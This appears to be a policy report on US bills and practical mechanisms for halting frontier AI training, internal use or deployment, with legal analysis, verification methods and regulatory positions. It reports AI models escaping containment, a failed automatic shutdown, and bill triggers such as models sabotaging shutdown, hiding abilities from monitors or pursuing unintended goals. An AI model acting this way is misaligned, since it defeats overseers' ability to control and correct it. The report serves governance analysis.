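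The bill also tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The phrase appears among the rules for licensing assessors, so it probably refers to corrective action by them. Even if it covered developers, the penalty clause lists violations of particular subsections and does not mention these rules. (The list has at least one apparent mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports, which asks nothing of developers, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep records.)

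Section 4 covers most of the other ways safety management can be deficient. It applies to more companies, those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. They must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, have an outside auditor check every year that they are following it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is again $1 million a day for each violation. As in California, a developer could be fined for leaving out a required element or skipping a promised test, but the federal penalty would grow until the developer corrected the violation.

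The US attorney general, or the attorney general of any state that has signed up, could also ask a court for an injunction to make the developer comply with section 4. This is the closest the bill comes to stopping work because of deficient management. If a developer had skipped a test that its framework requires before release, a court could order it to withhold the model until it had run the test, without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous.

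The same route might work against the developer that rejected its assessor's advice. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could perhaps require every framework to include a promise to carry out the assessor's recommendations. A developer that then ignored them would break its own framework and face both fines and an injunction. Developers would probably challenge such a rule, arguing that Congress chose to make the recommendations advisory.

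Large developers would also have to register. Under the bill, they "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, and the penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The Under Secretary has no stated power to reject it on safety grounds, so it is not equivalent to the certificate an airline needs to fly.

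#### The assessors' incentives

The developer chooses its own assessor, and the bill does not provide for anyone else to pay. An assessor that finds too many problems may lose a client that is very hard to replace, since few companies are large enough to need an assessor. At the Odfjell terminal in Rotterdam, Lloyd's kept renewing the environmental certificate despite the faults it had found. The bill tries to prevent such leniency by requiring assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding. Because assessors could lose their licences, they also have a reason to report every problem they see, and perhaps to add unnecessary recommendations to protect themselves. They would face little risk of being sued, because people harmed by a model could sue its assessor only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

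A violation that lasted a whole year would cost at most $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue. A published opinion that its safety measures are inadequate might harm a developer more than the penalty, because business customers would read it, and so would the lawyers of anyone the model later injured. OSHA's press releases changed behaviour far more than the fines they announced could explain, and the FRONTIER Act may depend on a similar effect. However, the developer is allowed to redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security and its methods of preventing risk, and these redactions could well hide the most important weakness.

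The Commerce Department would have 180 days after the bill's enactment to write its licensing rules. Developers would then have to hire an assessor within a year of the first suitable one receiving a licence, so the first reports might not arrive until about two years after the bill became law.

#### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill may not fully displace them. California's SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and the state could argue that this duty survives because it is neither a disclosure nor an audit requirement.

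### The power to stop a model

Section 8 is much stronger and has no waiting period. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

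The bill's use of "imminent" is unclear. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which seems to mean that the risk must exist now, even if the harm would come later. A government lawyer could argue that a model that could help someone make a pathogen next year already presents such a risk. The developer would answer that "imminent" then adds nothing, because any risk that exists is present. The developer's reading better suits a section about emergencies, but the government's is closer to the definition.

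On either reading, the Secretary has to make a finding about a model. The weak biological tests in the example would not be enough, because they leave it unknown whether the next model is dangerous, and section 8 requires evidence that it is. The assessor's report could help if it described something the model had done. If an assessor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

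#### From a provisional order to a final one

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to correct the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order served on 1 June, for example, would take effect at once and expire after 45 days, on 16 July. The developer would have until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, so by 11 July at the latest. To continue the stop, the Secretary would have to issue a final order before 16 July.

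A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. In this example, the Secretary could stop the developer until 14 October, four and a half months after the first order, before having to look at the evidence again.

The hearing would be held within the department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary appoints, but the government would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it. A grounded airline can get an independent ruling on the emergency much sooner. For an AI developer, 45 days can be a large part of a model's commercial life. After a final order, the developer could sue in the federal district court in Washington,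 which would have to move quickly. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

#### What the developer must do to restart

Every emergency order must state the criteria for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must rescind the order, wholly or in part, when the developer meets the criteria or when the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for rescission at any time and must receive an answer within 14 days.

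The restart conditions therefore cover the model's danger but not the management failure behind it. A developer that released a dangerous model because its tests were poor could restart by adding a safeguard to that model, without improving its tests. The Secretary could try to include better testing in the criteria, but would have to lift the order as soon as the immediate danger had passed, even if the developer had not met the criteria.

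The Secretary could limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or make it depend on whether particular safeguards are in place. An order might let a company's safety researchers study a model that its other staff may not use. It would also bind the company's affiliates and successors, and by default it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A developer therefore could not escape an order by renaming the model, as some bus companies have done by renaming themselves. It could still use a different model it had finished before the order, unless the Secretary named that one too.

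Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, about 5 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue. A company might be willing to pay that for a very valuable model, but its managers would be less willing to risk the other penalty, up to ten years in prison for a willful violation.

### Whether section 8 would have changed the events of June

Under section 8, Anthropic would have received the preliminary basis for the order, the criteria for lifting it and, most likely, a chance to fix the problem first. It might not have received a hearing in time, because the June controls lasted 18 days and the Secretary would have up to 30 days to decide after a request. An application to rescind the order would have been quicker, since it has a 14-day limit.

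The government might also have struggled to meet the test. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and Anthropic said that rival models could find the same flaws. It is uncertain how much this argument would have helped the company, because the bill, in a separate exclusion for public information, disregards anything available only from other AI models.

The sponsors also wanted to rule out improvised orders. Under the bill, any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk only by using section 8. A developer could ask a court to block any other order made for that reason.

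This clause has a large gap because it depends on the government's reason for acting. Officials who thought a model somewhat useful to foreign hackers, but not catastrophic, could still send an export-control letter with no hearing, no time limit and no conditions for lifting it. The government would then need to follow far less procedure for a lesser danger than for the gravest one. A developer could claim that the real reason was catastrophic risk, but this would be hard to prove if the letter contained as little explanation as the one in June.

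### The two other bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had just disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Each bill has a different trigger.

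| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has occurred | A system has, or could easily acquire, certain abilities |
| Authority | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | New cabinet-level agency |
| What stops | Development, deployment or internal use | Operation of a model, or access to it | Development and deployment |
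| Duration | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | Permanent for superintelligence; a pause for other advanced AI until rules exist |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison | $20 million a day | "Corporate death penalty"; 20 years in prison |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower in one respect, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that an incident "has occurred". The possible incidents are:

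- a model sabotages or interferes with an instruction to shut it down
- it behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

Taken literally, the last of these would cover many ordinary failures, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner. The main protection for developers is that any order must be proportionate to the incident. But the bill would not let the Secretary act on a danger that somebody had spotted before it caused an incident, whereas a deficiency finding allows a regulator to do so.

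An incident also counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could therefore argue that the Hugging Face incident, which made the bill seem urgent, began in a test and would not have triggered it. The government would reply that the test ended once the models escaped. The bill gives that reply some support, because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The European Commission faces much the same argument over the AI Act.

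The bill does punish one management failure directly. It covers companies that offer others systems costing more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts, and could be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking it. This would be like fining the chlorine plant's owner for having no emergency shut-off valve, even if nothing had leaked.

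A company could challenge an order sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary had not answered within five days. It could also petition a federal court of appeals within 60 days of the order. The company would have to comply in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

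#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

This bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, whether or not an incident had occurred and however well a company managed safety. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any such systems that existed.

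The first definition does not mention danger, and today's best models already match people at many intellectual tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong unless the final text sets a high bar for "broad". The second definition is much closer to what worries the bill's supporters, but a regulator would find it far harder to test.

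The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until the agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Of the three bills, only this one would require something like an airline's certificate. If its rules covered safety management, the agency could refuse approval because of a deficiency without having to show that a catastrophe was near. But the pause would apply to every developer, however well it managed safety.

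### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action after that. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models because of the Hugging Face incident. Committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer and none had reached the floor by 17 September.

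Lieu said on 6 August that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year because models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress has not passed by the time it ends on 3 January 2027.

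## How an order to stop training, internal use or deployment would work

The FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a developer from training a model, using it internally or deploying it. A developer can stop one of these activities and continue the others. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models, and four days later it released a new model (Le Recul, *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles*, 2026). Such voluntary pauses are the best available evidence of how a halt to training works.

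### Stopping training

A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's numerical values and the other data needed to resume. Engineers stop the run by cancelling it in the software that assigns work to the chips. They can later restart it from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then, usually at most a few hours' worth.

Training is therefore easier to stop than a reactor, which still needs cooling, or a tank terminal, which someone has to empty. The company mainly loses time, because it can use the idle chips to serve customers. Its next model will arrive later, perhaps after a competitor's. The company loses much more if it can no longer trust the checkpoint, because a model resumed from it keeps everything it has learned, including unwanted behaviour. After a model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, OpenAI decided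 to abandon that run and start a new one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The developer's own engineers would have to carry out the order, and they may not be able to do so immediately. In the September incident, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A regulator would be wise to have developers demonstrate a shutdown before it needs to order one. If a developer refused to obey, the data centre operator could cut the power, though this might also disable services that should keep running.

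An order also has to specify which kind of training it covers. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), in August the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and continued smaller-scale training.

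If an order covered only pretraining, the company could keep making its existing models more capable and continue reinforcement learning, the stage at which models may run code and use tools. But an order against all post-training would also block the further training that companies often use to correct a model's faults. Small experiments pose a similar problem. A developer that kept using them to find better training methods during a halt could make up some of the lost time afterwards, but much safety research also depends on small experiments.

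Halting training removes the danger that the run will produce a more capable model, or that the model will do damage while it is learning. It does nothing about models that already exist. A checkpoint is a usable model, so staff could use a half-trained model unless the order also restricted its use, and someone could steal it. The order should therefore require the developer to store its checkpoints securely rather than delete them, because investigators may need them.

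### Checking that training has stopped

Outsiders can look for the hardware that a large training run needs, even though they cannot see the run itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes ruling out computers that could not support a large run, then verifying that nobody is using the remaining computers for one. The paper targets large runs because researchers do not understand the dangers of AI well enough to define a dangerous run directly.

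Suppose an order bans any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days. A cluster of 10,000 would take 289 days, and one of 1,000 would take almost eight years. Inspectors could therefore largely ignore the smallest cluster if it worked alone.

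The developer might instead link many small clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as a growing challenge for inspectors, or rent chips abroad. An order therefore has to apply to the company wherever it works. The FRONTIER Act would extend orders to affiliates and to later models trained largely on the stopped model's outputs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that measurements such as power draw may show whether a data centre is developing AI or serving customers. A large training run tends to keep all its chips busy day and night, whereas customer demand rises and falls. If a developer said a 100-megawatt site was used only to serve customers, but it drew 95 megawatts at both noon and 4 a.m., an inspector would have good reason to ask for the job records. The power readings alone would not prove a violation, because some customers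 run large jobs overnight. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts at tasks, which uses the chips much as serving customers does. The paper also proposes on-site inspections and satellite images, including infrared ones, to find data centres that a developer has not declared.

Both papers concern agreements between countries. A regulator that has stopped one company on its own territory can also read that company's records, question its staff and prosecute anyone who lies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could watch the software that assigns work to the chips. But a company can falsify its records, as StarFlite's managers allegedly did with pilots' tests, so inspectors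 should compare them with electricity meter readings and cloud providers' bills. With such access, a regulator could probably confirm that a company had stopped its largest runs, but it would have much more trouble confirming that nobody was running small experiments.

### Stopping internal use

To stop internal use, a developer would cut off its employees' and software agents' access to the model and shut down the copies that serve them. This removes the risk that the model will damage the company's systems or influence how its successor is built. Anthropic considers that influence a serious possibility. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), models widely used inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of later models and the evidence about their safety.

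"Deployment" can cover internal use as well as release to customers, so an order meant to stop both should name each one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that most of the definitions it examined left room for a broader reading of "deploy", and some explicitly included internal use.

A complete stop to internal use could make the company less safe. Leading developers use models to write much of their code and to help monitor other models. At OpenAI, simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and expects models to do most of its security work soon. If an order switched off the monitoring models while customers were still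 using the company's products, an attack might go unnoticed. An older model could take over the monitoring, but it might miss things that a newer one would catch.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident suggests a better design. The company stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before deciding whether it could resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the new, more secure environments. A regulator could similarly stop all work that combines a capable model with risky access, exempt essential monitoring, and clear the remaining workloads one at a time.

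An order could also ban using a model for a particular purpose. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Under such a limit, a developer could still use the model for safety work. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer might use the same assistant to improve a monitoring tool and then to speed up a training program.

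Internal use is the hardest of the three activities to verify. Customers notice when a product is withdrawn, but they cannot see whether the company's staff still use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders learn about internal use only when companies choose to disclose it. Power measurements would not help much, because an employee's request uses the chips in the same way as a customer's. A regulator would need access logs, evaluators inside the company and employees willing to report violations.

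### Stopping deployment

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop offering it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. The developer blocks customers' requests or sends them to another model, and any cloud company that resells the model has to do the same. Inspectors can easily check this, since anyone with an account can try to use the model. The main complication is that a company could offer the same model under a different name, so inspectors may also need to compare models' answers or look at the company's records.

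Stopping deployment prevents customers from misusing the model and their software agents from doing damage with it. It does not affect training or internal use, or stop someone who has stolen a copy from using it.

The order can let some customers keep access. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), provides for releasing some models to defined groups of trusted users before general availability. A regulator could do the reverse by restricting a released model to approved users. This would suit a model that helps security teams find flaws in their own software but would also help criminals. The developer would have to check who the users were and watch for stolen accounts.

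An order could also require a rollback, meaning that the developer replaces the model with an older one. This works only if the older model lacks the same fault, and some customers' software may not work properly with it. For a hospital that uses the new model to sort urgent test results, an instant switch could be more dangerous than another week with the faulty model. Developers should therefore know which customers provide critical services and test a replacement with them in advance. A short, supervised exemption would give those without a working replacement time to switch, much as officials let some patients stay in suspended trials at Johns Hopkins.

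These orders work only if the regulator issues them before the developer publishes the model's weights. After that, anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that safeguards on deployment are effective only while the developer keeps the weights secure. A regulator could order websites to take the files down, which would slow their spread but not remove existing copies.

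### Partial orders

A regulator will often be able to deal with a problem without stopping a whole activity. The table compares four partial orders.

| Order | What could continue | How to check it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training runs above a set size | Smaller runs, internal use and sales | Chip counts, power data and job records | Better methods make small runs more productive |
| No new releases | Training, internal use and existing products | Public access | Unreleased models keep improving |
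| Approved users only | Supervised use by selected customers | Customer lists and access logs | Approved users' accounts can be stolen |
| No use without named safeguards | Any work that has the safeguards | Tests of each safeguard | The list may omit an important safeguard |

A limit on the size of training runs is the closest equivalent to the FAA's cap on Boeing's production, but it would limit growth in capability less reliably. An example in Anthropic's policy assumes that computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. A cap on computing power would reduce that growth to threefold a year. After two years, a run at the cap would be equivalent to one using nine times as much computing power with the original methods. The regulator would have to lower the limit over time to hold capability steady.

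A ban on new releases reduces the reward for skipping safety tests while letting the company keep the revenue from its current products. Anthropic has tried this voluntarily by pausing the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). But a long ban would widen the gap between the models the company has and those the public knows about, which would make internal use matter more.

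Requiring named safeguards is the most precise option. For example, an order could bar training with internet tools unless the developer had isolated the environment and shown that its monitoring and shutdown worked. The order could also borrow a rule that OpenAI set for itself in August. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. After the failed shutdown in September, a regulator would want to see the rule work in a drill before relying on it.

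### Developers' own promises to pause

Many developers have promised to stop under some conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* examined 12 companies' published policies in December 2025 and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Typically, the company promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous before adequate safeguards are ready. A missing safeguard is close to a finding that the safety management system is deficient, so these promises can apply earlier than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

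The best-known promise has since become much weaker. In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). It replaced this commitment in February 2026. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

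Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that could fully replace its research scientists and engineers or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, Anthropic has promised no delay, although it says it would "strongly consider" one.

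The change upset people who had taken the earlier promise to be binding. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. But California's SB 53 allows a company to rewrite its own policy. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy also normally decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

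Even so, both companies paused work in 2026. Anthropic temporarily stopped some advanced training because of the summer's incidents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In September, OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It would restart only after validating its fixes and completing further adversarial testing. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI described resuming frontier training with stronger defences, including offline environments that its strongest models had tried to break out of.

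In November Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay.

A developer can therefore pause without being obliged to. But each company chose what to stop, for how long and what would count as fixed. Under a stop order, a regulator would make those decisions. Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Amodei now wants the law to block training or deployment when models reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research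 and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement to slow down. A stop order against one company would not settle that disagreement, because its competitors could continue.

### Matching an order to a finding

Suppose an assessor finds that a developer opened 40 incident investigations in a year and closed none of them. The developer's procedure requires it to find and correct the cause of each incident within 60 days, so staff are not following the procedure. In 12 of the incidents, a model used unauthorised internet access during training or testing. The other 28 were minor faults. The assessor reports this in January, and the developer promises to close the 12 serious cases by April, but by June it has closed none of them.

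The unfinished investigations suggest that whatever caused the 12 incidents could cause another. They are little evidence of risk from pretraining, during which the model takes no actions, or from a product that only answers questions. The narrowest useful order would therefore forbid training and tests in which a model of similar or greater capability can run code and might reach the internet. If one of the 12 incidents had involved a customer's agent, the order would also need to cover similar agents in deployment.

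Some work would have to continue:

- Staff must keep monitoring the models that customers use and repairing security flaws.
- They must preserve the logs and checkpoints from all 12 incidents.
- Investigators must be able to run the models involved, in an isolated environment, to reproduce what happened. A complete ban on internal use would stop the company from meeting the restart conditions.

The regulator could then set these restart conditions:

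1. For each of the 12 incidents, the developer identifies the cause and corrects it. If it cannot find the cause, it adds a safeguard that would have prevented the incident whatever the cause was.
2. Someone outside the team responsible tests each correction.
3. A named manager takes charge of overdue investigations and has the authority to hold back training runs because of them.
4. The assessor chooses four of the closed cases and checks them in detail, including by interviewing the staff involved.
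5. The developer resumes with small runs, and moves to larger ones only after it has closed new investigations on time for 60 days.

The assessor's checks matter because the order gives staff a reason to rush to close cases, as the suspension at Johns Hopkins gave review boards a reason to approve studies too quickly. The trial period tests whether the company has fixed its procedure as well as cleared the backlog.

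The developer could resume some work before dealing with all 12 cases. If five of them concerned one testing system, it could restart small runs on other systems once it had dealt with the other seven cases and met the remaining conditions for those runs. A broader order would make sense if the developer's logs were too poor to show which systems the incidents involved. The regulator would then have to stop all work in which the developer's models could reach the internet, including work by deployed agents, and let each part resume once the developer showed it was unaffected.

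## Whether deficient safety management should be enough to halt AI work

The developer with 12 uncorrected incidents has ignored its own procedure and missed a deadline, but nobody has shown that any of its models is about to cause a catastrophe. People who accept these facts still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop any of its work. Some would only fine the company, while others would have required it to get permission before starting.

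### Four positions

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would let the government examine a model but not block its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but it would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Companies that broke their safety and reporting duties would face "enforceable consequences", which OpenAI does not specify, and would remain liable for severe harm.

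In a commentary that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that liability cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan also points out that the plan is weakest when CAISI is busiest, because a missed deadline counts as permission, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. But Khan accepts that it is legitimate to try to prevent a single government censor from blocking a company's release.

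The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency halt, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. It would address deficient safety management mainly through fines and published assessments.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In its full proposal, Anthropic (2026) lists four violations that could justify a ban on further deployments, and only one is a finding that the developer's models are dangerous. The others are that the developer has not completed a required report or evaluation, that the outside evaluator was not independent or qualified, and that the evaluator had too little time or access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, however, seems to call for a narrower legal power, to block or deter dangerous deployments.

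An agency could therefore block a developer's next model over a missing report. This is a narrow version of the Seveso approach. It would not cover a developer that ignores its own incident procedure, and it does not mention training among its remedies. Anthropic presents this proposal as one option and says policymakers could begin with a lighter one. Its chief executive has since called for a power to block training too.

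*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes setting the consequences in advance. Without adequate safeguards, a developer could not release a model that had reached the third of four risk levels, or continue developing one that it expected to reach the fourth before the next tests.

Supporters of prior approval would require developers to show that their work is safe enough before they start it. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe, for example 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI, and that developers show their risk is below it. The evidence would cover the model's behaviour and internal workings as well as the company's security, emergency plans and safety culture, so a company could fail to meet the requirement because of bad management.

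Probably nobody could have met that standard in 2024, so taken literally it would have been a ban. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a case for meeting it. They also did not say what period the probability should cover. A regulator could accept weaker evidence, but then the decision would depend more on officials' judgement than on the number.

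*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes licences for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and for applications built on licensed models. The regulator could revoke licences and order shutdowns. A data centre with about 250 chips of the kind assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each) would need a licence, even though it would take more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. The scheme would therefore reach far beyond frontier developers.

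Opponents of licensing resist even voluntary steps towards it. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary testing about three hours before the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had called that morning. Sacks reportedly said the industry feared that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, slow American companies and allow China to take the lead. The draft had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House released a version of the order on 2 June.

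| Position | Main supporters | What would happen to the developer with 12 uncorrected incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and disclosure | OpenAI | Its failure becomes public and it may pay a fine, but its work continues |
| Halt for imminent danger | Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Its work continues unless a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Halt for serious or uncorrected deficiency | The Seveso Directive; in part Anthropic and Ayobami | The risky training stops until it corrects the causes |
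| Prior approval | Wasil and colleagues; ControlAI | The regulator can refuse or withdraw permission |

### Whether bad management predicts harm

At Longford and Texas City, management failures came long before the explosions. OpenAI's September incident was similar on a smaller scale, since an earlier drill might have shown that the automatic shutdown did not work.

The evidence that a company's overall safety management predicts how its models behave is much weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received the highest grades. By late September, all three had disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. They probably had more to report because they had the most capable models and watched them more closely. Even so, nobody could have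 used the grades to identify which companies were about to have an incident.

Tests of the models themselves give the grades a little more support. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. DeepSeek and Mistral, which both publish open-weight models, also received failing grades. But the match between the grades and the test results is loose, and it does not show that poor management caused the behaviour.

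A supporter of halts can reply that a deficiency finding only has to show that one company would probably fail to notice or control a particular danger, not how that company ranks against others. A regulator learns far more about what could happen next from a finding that the automatic shutdown does not work than from a grade of C. This is a good reply, but it justifies halts only for specific deficiencies with a clear link to harm.

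### Waiting for danger, or acting without a standard

A rule that allows a halt only when danger is imminent can reward a developer for testing poorly. Most of the evidence that a model is dangerous comes from the developer's own tests, so thorough testing may give the government grounds for a halt that weak testing would not. A power to halt work because the tests are inadequate removes that advantage. The government can also use this power earlier, which matters because no order can recall a model after someone has stolen or published its weights.

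Voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, which Wasil and colleagues quote, already advises developers to stop developing and offering a system that presents catastrophic risks, even if harm is not imminent, until they can control those risks adequately.

But there is no agreed standard for what counts as managing those risks well enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' frameworks differ in how they define risk levels, how often they test, and how much margin they leave before a danger threshold. As a result, Ayobami writes, one company could pause a model while another considers a similar one safe to release. Writing a standard may take years. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

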